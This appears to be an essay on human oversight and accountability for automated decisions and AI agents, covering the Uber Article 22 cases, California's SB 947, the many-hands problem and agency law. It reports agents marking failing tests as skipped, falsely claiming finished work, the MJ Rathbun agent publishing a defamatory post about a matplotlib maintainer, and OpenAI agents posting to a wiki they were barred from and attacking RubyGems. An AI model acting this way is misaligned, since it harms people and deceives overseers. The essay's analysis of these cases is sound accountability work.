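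The person who is supposed to stop an agent from doing harm is usually its user, who also wants it to finish her task. Each request for permission interrupts that task, so after enough of them she approves without reading. Mitchell and colleagues worry that these approvals could make later agents harder to supervise. If a developer treats approval as a sign of success when training a model, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the training will favour confident, skimmable summaries over ones that help a user find the problem.

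This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the evidence that people lose their skills comes mostly from older kinds of automation, early studies of chatbots and users' own accounts. Nobody has yet spent a few years following people who supervise agents to see how much their skills decline. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as it carries out a plan. That is a real difference, although it may only mean that people will make more serious mistakes before they adapt.

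There is better evidence about what users have to catch. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents. They used a language model to find posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types.

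Some of these failures make reviewers' shortcuts unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers often trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In the Reddit posts, 11.5% of the failures were departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. One agent was asked to make some failing tests pass and marked them to be skipped. Another 10.3% of the failures were false reports of what the agent had done. In one case, an agent said it had finished a job but had left one of 15 files unchanged.

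People post when something annoys them, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users short descriptions of failures and asked how serious each one was and how easily they would notice it. Users thought the more serious failures were harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. For instance, users ranked an agent bypassing a security control as highly serious and hard to spot, while excessive flattery is visible on the screen.

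If that is right, human reviewers are best at catching the least serious failures. But participants only gave their opinions, and nobody planted failures to test which ones they would catch. Familiarity may explain part of the pattern, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice. Users also can't report failures they never noticed.

Several participants had already changed how they worked. One, whose agent had gone beyond the task, now compares the files before and after instead of trusting the agent's summary. She and Tom both need evidence that doesn't come from the systems they are checking.

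### Uber's risk team in Kraków

When four Uber drivers lost their accounts, a Dutch court had to decide how much human involvement is enough for a decision not to count as solely automated. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Uber had told the drivers that they had committed fraud and that its decision was final. Three of its messages to them gave no details of the alleged fraud.

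Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, software first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then decided whether to deactivate the account. Under internal protocols, they were to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

The court of first instance accepted this in 2021, holding that there was human intervention because two employees had to agree, according to the summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*. If two reviewers judged independently and each missed half of the wrong flags, only a quarter would get past both. But two people who see the same screen, follow the same protocol and have the same target will tend to miss the same flags, so the second reviewer adds very little.

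On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples of, or figures on, cases in which the Kraków team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. TaxiPoint adds that Uber hadn't made the reviewers' qualifications clear. The court concluded that Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

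Uber lost because it couldn't show that the staff in Kraków had studied each file carefully, and a company that relies on human review is the only party with records of how its reviewers work. The staff may still have been careful, as the ruling doesn't establish that they approved everything they saw.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before it deactivated his account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview is a good sign because it can bring in facts that the software lacks, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer was free to change the outcome. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision (discussed in Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

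Because of the interview, the fourth driver also had no right to an explanation of the algorithm's part in the decision. The court ordered Uber to tell the other three how the automated decision had worked, and rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified telling them nothing. But it read the GDPR's right to this information as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and he notes that Austria's regulator had ruled the other way in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a real reviewer improves the decision but no longer has to explain the algorithm under this provision.

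In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to follow the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint, filed on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. Uber said that it strongly disagreed with the decision and would appeal, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026).

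### "Solely", "strongly" and "primarily"

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies can try to avoid it by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number while the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could have said that a person made the decision, and neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

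The judgment doesn't define what counts as relying "strongly" on a score. In the SCHUFA case that hardly mattered, because the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a bank that refused 70% of applicants with poor scores.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires companies such as Uber to have a human take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, even if the worker is self-employed. It also requires nearly everything Tom needs. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and these staff must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. However, the directive sets no minimum time per case, so people could still dispute whether a platform that allows 72 seconds has "enough staff".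 Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and its effect will depend heavily on how their inspectors and courts interpret such phrases.

California uses a different test in SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used.

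| Rule | When it applies | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing | Review the case in earnest, or the decision needs an exception such as consent |
| Platform Work Directive | A platform restricts, suspends or ends an account | Take the decision, and review it if the worker asks |
| SB 947, "solely" | An employer disciplines or dismisses on a system's output alone | Nothing can cure this, because the law forbids it |
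| SB 947, "primarily" | The output is the main basis for discipline or dismissal | Corroborate it with the system's data or other evidence |

SB 947 doesn't define "primarily relies", and employers and workers are likely to fight over its meaning in court, according to the National Law Review. Once somebody shows that an employer used a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Putting the burden on the employer is sensible, as the Uber case shows. It also makes sense in cases like Andon Labs' dismissal of a shop worker on the recommendation of its agent Luna, because only the company had the logs.

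The law is weaker on what counts as corroboration, because the reviewer may use the same data that the system used. If a faulty clock records a punctual employee as late, the system will flag her, and the reviewer can confirm the flag by checking the same clock records. An earlier version of the bill required "an independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law allows a reviewer to look at personnel files or interview witnesses, but doesn't require it.

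The penalty is $500 per violation. If the state caught one violation in 100, skipping a review would cost an employer $5 on average, less than the $6 for ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $36 an hour. An employer would be unwise to rely on this calculation, because public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, and employees may try to enforce the law through a separate California statute.

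### What the veto and the amendments removed

SB 947 is narrower than its predecessor, SB 7. Both houses of the legislature passed SB 7 in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). SB 7 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, evaluation, promotion and work assignments. It would have protected independent contractors as well as employees, and in most cases employers would have had to tell people about a system before using it, according to the National Law Review. Newsom objected that the notice rules would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

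The 2026 bill then lost several provisions in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) summarizes its successive versions. Early versions covered deactivating a worker's account, let workers sue for damages themselves, and gave them a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The law as passed covers only employees, leaves enforcement mainly to officials, and replaces the copy with a description.

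A Californian in the position of the Amsterdam drivers would therefore get nothing from it. Ride-hailing drivers in the state generally work as independent contractors, and "deactivation" is no longer in the text. If the same software blocked a driver in Amsterdam and one in Los Angeles for the same reason, only the Amsterdam driver could demand to know whether a person had looked at the case.

### What employers object to

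Delay is a better objection to requiring human review than the cost of reviewers. Fraud can continue while a case waits for a reviewer, and a driver whom passengers accuse of violence shouldn't keep driving in the meantime, so some automatic blocks are easy to defend. A rule could allow a platform to block an account at once for a short time, require a person to decide within a day or two, and make the platform pay for lost work if the flag was wrong. Having to pay would give the platform a reason to keep its flags accurate. European law is stricter. The Dutch authority treated Uber's temporary blocks as automated decisions too, and the directive requires a person to decide on suspensions.

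Employers can also point out that human judgment can make decisions worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of hiring found that managers who more often overruled a test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. A reviewer can reject a correct flag because he likes the driver. If this happens in 2% of cases, as with Tom, it is enough to spoil a good system.

Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would help people evade them. The argument has some merit, because if drivers learn that the software flags three cancelled trips in an hour, some will stop at two. But a reviewer can tell a driver the specific accusation and hear his answer without publishing the rules, and the Amsterdam court didn't ask Uber to reveal everything.

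The hardest objection is that some systems make too many decisions for people to review each one. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim, a foundation argues that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation also breach Article 22. Together these affect a driver's income at least as much as a suspension does, but nobody could review the price of each ride before the passenger gave up waiting. If the law is to control such decisions, people will have to review the rule that sets the prices and test its results across many drivers.

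### When review works

Some reviewers catch the software's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer's risk score before they decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

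The staff had advantages that Tom lacks. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had some impression of the risk that didn't depend on the score. They were also trained for the work and used to making the decision themselves. The result comes from one office and one fault, and the staff didn't catch every error, but it is a good reason not to conclude from the radiologists that people always defer.

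An organisation can create some of these conditions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that it reduced reliance on a system's wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so a company that lets its staff choose will probably get a less effective one. The paper on agents also recommends regular breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having them do some work without AI so that they remember how. It warns against choosing a reviewer who benefits when the output is approved, which rules out most people who use an agent to finish their own work.

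Reviewers can make better decisions when they have fewer approvals to consider. An agent could finish a batch of related changes and present them together, after ordinary software has checked everything that doesn't need judgment. In Tom's case, the company could pay for nine reviewers or raise the threshold so that the software flags 48 couriers a day instead of 400. With the higher threshold, the software would miss some fraud, but a reviewer would have time to call the couriers it flagged.

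A company can also test whether a reviewer is paying attention by slipping 20 flags that it knows to be false into his queue each month. If Tom rejects 18 of them, he is reading the cases, but if he confirms 18, the software is making the decisions, regardless of the company's protocol. His rate of agreement with the software doesn't show whether he is paying attention, because a reviewer who confirms 99% of the flags may have excellent software or may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse them to punish staff. A poor result may be the fault of whoever set the quota. But a company that kept the results, along with its reviewers' caseloads and the number of decisions they had overturned, could give a court the evidence that Uber failed to produce in 2023.

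## What is lost when no one can tell who is behind an automated system?

Someone harmed by an anonymous AI agent has no company to take to court. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam, by contrast, knew which company had closed their accounts. They couldn't find out what Uber's reviewers in Kraków had done, but a court could order the company to explain and make it pay when it didn't.

Suppose Nadia owns a flower shop, and an automated system starts posting false reviews of it. She may have no idea who operates the system. Or she may find out that it belongs to a rival chain of florists, where everyone can truthfully say that they never asked for false reviews. What she loses depends on which of these is true:

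| What Nadia needs | Nobody knows who the operator is | The chain is the operator, but nobody there chose to post false reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to stop the system | The review site can block its accounts, but the operator can open more | The chain can switch it off the same day |
| An explanation | She can't ask anyone what the system's instructions were | Each employee can explain only her own part |
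| Compensation | Nobody pays | The chain can pay |
| Deterrence | The operator risks nothing while he stays hidden | The chain may lose money, but no employee expects to suffer |

An operator who weighs the risks will multiply the penalty by the chance that somebody identifies him. If that chance falls from one in two to one in 100, a $2,000 fine must rise to $100,000 to deter him equally. A careless operator doesn't weigh the penalty, because he never imagined that his system could hurt anyone. In his case, the main loss is that nobody can tell him to turn the system off.

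### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the **problem of many hands** in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The person at the top is simple to blame but may have known nothing about it. Blaming everyone equally treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the plan through.

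Thompson preferred to judge people individually. By his test, an official is responsible if something she did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and she wasn't acting in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance doesn't excuse her if she was at fault for not finding out.

Suppose a marketing manager at the florist chain told an AI agent to get the chain's ratings above those of local rivals. A technician gave the agent accounts on the review sites, a supplier had trained it to keep trying when a method failed, and a supervisor had stopped reading its logs. If any one of these things had not happened, there would have been no false reviews. Nobody decided to lie about Nadia's shop, but Thompson's test still distinguishes between the people involved. The manager should have seen where such a goal might lead, and the supervisor could have read the logs, while the technician probably had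 no reason to expect lies.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argued that when people look for a single culprit and don't find one, they tend to conclude that nobody was at fault. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. She thought several people were at fault in that case. The machine's code had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safety locks that earlier models had, tested the software badly, and been slow to believe the hospitals.

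She described other habits that let people avoid answering for software. People treat bugs as unavoidable and blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming responsibility for what the programs do. Blaming the computer sounds more plausible today because an AI agent may have chosen the harmful action, but somebody still gave the agent its goal and its accounts.

When a forum can't work out who did what, it can hold the whole organisation to account. Bovens counts this as one of four options, along with holding to account the person in charge, every member, or each individual according to her part. It is often the practical choice, since an outsider can make an organisation pay without understanding how it works inside. But the money comes from shareholders, or from taxpayers, as with Robodebt, and the people who made the mistakes may hardly notice.

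### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, and for almost a week nobody knew whose agent it was. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. After receiving many poor AI-written contributions, the volunteers had begun to require that a human who understands any new code vouch for it.

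Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the request. The volunteers keep such tasks for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than it would have taken him to fix the code, so that a newcomer could learn from it, and he thought that effort was wasted on an AI agent. The volunteers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a person either.

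The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then published an 1,100-word post about Shambaugh, who quotes parts of it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had searched his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, looked up personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. The post accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear that AI would replace him. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online and it kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

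Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to contact him, anonymously if they liked. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers without registering, so no company could simply shut it down, though GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, could have suspended its account. Shambaugh slightly overstated the difficulty when he wrote that finding out whose computer such an agent is running on is impossible in practice. Any company that sold the operator access to a model presumably had billing details that a court could demand, but few volunteers would file a lawsuit just to identify the operator.

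Readers of the agent's post had nobody to complain to, unlike readers of another machine-written falsehood published about Shambaugh that week. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that he had never said or written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site withdrew the piece. The site admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and as Shambaugh observes, they all knew whom to be unhappy with.

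The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints parts of the statement with Shambaugh's analysis. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data, and it scheduled its own work. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported that people were angry about the attack, the operator replied, "you should act more professional." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, but didn't explain why the agent had kept running for six more days.

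The operator also switched between models from several suppliers, so any one supplier looking for misuse would have seen only a fragment of what the agent was doing. This adds a version of the many-hands problem to the anonymity, because even with the operator's name, Shambaugh couldn't have got the full story from any one supplier.

A file of plain English instructions set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not stand down when it was right and not be an asshole. None of the instructions called for an attack on anyone. They did encourage the agent to edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about not standing down was added. If that is true, even the operator doesn't know who wrote one of the instructions that may have mattered most.

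### Who wrote the attack?

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without the operator's direction or approval | 75% | The research and writing were too fast for a person, and the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, waited six days and stayed anonymous |
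| A person wrote it and posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent do this before, and people often pose as agents |

The agent's timetable is the best evidence that a human didn't write the attack. With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's GitHub activity and found that it had run for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. A person would have had to sleep during that time. The timetable is much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, since typing an order takes a few seconds.

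Any story about a runaway agent warrants caution. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that people were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, and 404 Media cites the same network as an example of people exaggerating what agents do. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, which offered a way to profit from it. Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists unconnected to the agent.

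Nobody can check his odds, because the public record covers what the agent did on GitHub and its blog but not the operator's messages, the earlier versions of the instruction file, or which model wrote the attack. The operator could have made up the file, although the agent published nearly the same text. The operator's statement also includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not". A court would have asked about that line and about the six days.

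Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is true for the next victim, but the operator's intent still matters for judging whether they were careless or malicious and for preventing a repeat. Reminding people to check on their agents might have helped with a careless operator but would not stop a malicious one.

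Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online, because deleting it would have destroyed the only evidence outsiders could examine.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

The unknown operator can also be a very well-known company. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked or misused at least four outside systems, and the agents' origin stayed unclear for periods ranging from nine days to four months.

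| System | When the agents' activity began | What ended the uncertainty | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May | Outside researchers published their findings on 11 September | 123 |
| DSEwiki | 24 May | Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September | 103 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government heard about it on 10 September | 84 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | 9 |

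RubyGems distributes free software packages to programmers. When hundreds of malicious packages arrived in May, it stopped accepting new accounts for several days. SecurityWeek (2026) quoted Maciej Mensfeld of its security team, who worried that the attack "could be masking something more sophisticated" but admitted he had no proof. If he had known that the attackers were research agents, he could have looked for whatever such agents might want instead of having to prepare for a clever criminal.

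In September three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, argued that the packages came from OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names or author fields. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* adds that the agents had accessed 49 of the same files as the DSEwiki agents, which OpenAI had acknowledged a few days earlier. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence. That seems right, because anyone could have put "oai" in a package's name or author field.

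OpenAI then confirmed the incident and said its agents had been carrying out "benign tasks" and retrieving public information. The researchers say the agents also tried to steal users' credentials. According to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, RubyGems found no evidence that the agents succeeded, and it couldn't determine for itself whether AI agents had made the packages. The attribution therefore depends on the researchers' comparison and OpenAI's confirmation. This evidence is fairly strong, because a company has little reason to confess falsely to an attack.

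DSEwiki is a German-language site, about 25 years old, that hardly anyone still used. OpenAI's agents were working on timed web searches and apparently weren't supposed to write anything online, but they used the wiki to share answers. A moderator noticed on 2 June and began deleting their pages, but had no way of knowing whom to ask to stop the agents. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that at the peak the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

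According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the flood ended on 22 June, apart from one last burst in July. On 21 June, the site received visits from 13 internet addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that someone there had noticed the flood. The moderator needed about five more weeks to repair the wiki.

Internet addresses were less help in identifying the agents themselves. About 98.5% of their edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Microsoft rents computers to many customers, so the addresses didn't show which one was running the agents. The researchers inferred the customer's identity from the names the agents used and the visits from OpenAI's addresses, and they called their analysis preliminary. OpenAI at first said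 it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen, but acknowledged the "wiki incident" the next day.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Publicity alone doesn't explain this speed, since RubyGems announced within a day that it had been attacked and still waited four months to learn who was responsible. If a victim such as the Medicare portal hasn't noticed anything wrong, it may depend entirely on the operator to come forward.

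Once OpenAI had acknowledged the agents, people asked why it hadn't spoken up sooner. Willison suggested that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the later incidents, or knew about it and chose not to tell RubyGems. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack and excluded it from what METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, could investigate. He blames "whoever decided not to disclose this".

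That "whoever" is an example of the problem Thompson described. An engineer may have stopped the agents, a manager may have thought the matter trivial and a lawyer may have advised waiting, or one executive may have decided to keep quiet. The 13 addresses show that somebody at OpenAI looked at the wiki, but not who they were or whom they told.

### Identifiers and registries

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of an AI system have an **agent identifier**, much as each aircraft has a registration number. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it. Two of the problems they wanted to address were investigators not knowing whom to investigate and people not knowing whom to contact when a system needs shutting down. The wiki's moderator had the second problem on 2 June, and RubyGems had both.

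An identifier has to be hard to forge, or a criminal could put "oai" on his own packages and send investigators to the wrong company. OpenAI could have its network sign everything its agents send out. Signatures would cover only traffic that uses that network as intended. Mynavi News reports that some of the wiki agents' connections came through an anonymity network, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

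A **registry** connects the identifier to a person or company. It could work like the register of car number plates, where a passer-by can report a number but only the police can look up the owner. A delegation credential could also supply the name, since it records who gave the agent its authority. Shambaugh asks for rules of this kind, including one that requires platforms to enforce them.

People who intend harm won't register their agents. But the operator of MJ Rathbun doesn't seem to have been a sophisticated criminal, and might well have filled in a form if GitHub had required one for agents. Websites could encourage registration by accepting work from agents with identifiers and turning other agents away. An unregistered agent can pose as a person, though, so to keep it out, a website has to make its human users prove they are human too.

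An identifier or a registry would lead Nadia to the florist chain's head office, but neither would address the problem of many hands. She would meet four people there, none of whom ever asked for false reviews.

### Checks on operators

Companies that sell access to models or rent out computers could verify their customers' identities, as banks do. An operator who spread the work among several suppliers could then be identified if one of them knew who the customer was, although explaining what the agent did would require every supplier's records.

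However, the check fails if an operator downloads a free model and runs it at home, which Shambaugh says many people can already do. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies providing computing power and online services could help cover such cases. That would catch operators who need to rent large amounts of computing power, but it would miss those running a small model on a laptop, which is enough to write 1,100 rude words about a volunteer.

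### The cost to people who need to stay anonymous

Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee might use an agent to publish evidence against her firm, and a dissident might use one to translate and post articles that could put him in prison. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign literature. The case involved a woman who had handed out leaflets against a school tax. It would be odd if she lost that protection because software had posted the leaflets for her.

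Keeping a registry of names can also do harm. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year, finding that illegal posts hadn't clearly decreased and that users had moved to foreign sites. An agent registry might fail in the same way, listing careful operators while malicious ones work from abroad.

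Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them, because he didn't want a witch hunt. He also suggested a way for the operator to prove control of the agent without giving a name. The operator would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. An operator who can be reached this way can stop the agent and explain what happened while remaining anonymous, but compensation and most deterrence still require a name.

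Requiring an agent to say that it is an agent and to give a working contact address imposes little burden. Rules could require a verified name only from agents that open accounts, spend money or change things on other people's systems, and the registry holding those names could release them only on a court's order. An agent that posts its owner's opinions on the owner's own site wouldn't need a verified name. The agent MJ Rathbun would still have needed one, because it had a GitHub account. A dissident's agent that opened an account would need one too, and the dissident would have to trust the courts of whichever country held the registry.

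### Logs, reports and a named manager

Duties to keep logs and report incidents help most when the organisation is known. A useful log for Nadia would record what the agent did, who set its goal, who gave it the accounts and who received the warnings. Applying Thompson's test requires this information, because the test depends on what each person contributed and knew.

Willison's two explanations for OpenAI's silence call for different duties. If OpenAI knew about RubyGems and said nothing, a duty to report would have applied. If it didn't know, it had nothing to report, and would instead have needed a duty to keep its logs and search them when a victim announces an attack.

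European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours after becoming aware of most personal data breaches to report them to the regulator. If a similar rule had covered the wiki, and OpenAI had understood what it was seeing on 21 June, its report would have been due on 24 June. It arrived on 5 September. OpenAI says that the industry has no clear standard for what to report, when or how, and has promised to publish more about its own approach. Mowshowitz wants disclosure to be mandatory, so that companies can't choose whether to disclose their own agents' misbehaviour.

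A mandatory reporting rule needs a threshold, or reports of trivial oddities would make the serious ones hard to find. One option is to require a report whenever an agent enters or changes someone else's system without permission. All four OpenAI incidents would probably qualify, including the wiki incident, which might have looked too minor to report under a rule based on the amount of damage.

Logs also reduce privacy, because an agent that handles someone's email leaves a record of that email. Deleting logs after 90 days would limit this problem, but the logs from the first day of the RubyGems attack would have disappeared on 9 August, a month before anyone publicly linked the attack to OpenAI. A company could keep the logs of its own tests for much longer, since these usually contain little or nothing about customers.

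An organisation can also decide in advance who will answer for a system. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the florist chain had made the marketing manager responsible for its review agent, she would have had a reason to ask what it was doing, and Nadia would have had someone to question. But the chain might name somebody too junior to change anything, who would then become another of Elish's crumple zones. A useful test is whether the named person can switch the system off without anyone's permission.

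## Who is liable when delegated software causes harm?

Once Nadia knows who manages the florist chain's review agent, she has someone to question. To get compensation, she also needs a legal reason for the chain to pay for something nobody there decided to do. Courts have long had rules for harm done by human delegates, and they are now working out how far those rules apply to software.

### Actual and apparent authority

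In law, an **agent** is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Suppose a firm employs a buyer, Ben, and tells him he may spend up to $500 on an order. Ben has **actual authority** to place orders within that limit and to do whatever the task ordinarily involves, such as agreeing on a delivery date. When he orders a $400 chair, the contract is between the supplier and the firm, and Ben owes the supplier nothing.

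If Ben orders a $900 desk, the firm may have to pay for that too. **Apparent authority** exists when a principal's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe that the delegate has authority. A supplier who knows Ben as the firm's purchasing manager, and whose earlier $900 invoices the firm has paid, can rely on his apparent authority without asking about a private limit. Ben can't create apparent authority by himself, by printing business cards, for example.

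Principals must also pay for some injuries their agents cause to strangers. If Ben carelessly hits a cyclist while collecting chairs in the firm's van, the firm owes her compensation even if it chose and trained him well. This **vicarious liability** usually covers what employees do in the course of their jobs, but not a private trip to the beach or the work of an independent courier.

### Why software fits badly

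American judges often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's briefing *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A program isn't a legal person, so it can't agree to act for anybody, own money or defend a lawsuit.

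Dickinson Wright considers this bad for companies, because a firm can't claim that its own tool did something unauthorised. But calling software a tool can also hurt a victim. The cyclist only has to prove that Ben was careless. If the van's brakes fail instead, she has to prove that somebody was careless about them or that the van was defective. A firm that replaces Ben with software no longer has an employee whose carelessness it must pay for. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) would address this by judging what programs do against objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people behind them responsible.

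Ben also owes the firm **fiduciary duties**, which require him to put its interests ahead of his own. If a supplier bribes him to order bad chairs, the firm can recover the bribe. A shopping program that favours sellers who pay its developer owes its user no such duty. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would give consumers' AI agents fiduciary duties. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that Amazon would have to make Alexa serve the customer's interests rather than Amazon's own. A program can't pay damages for disloyalty, so such a duty has to bind a company to have any effect.

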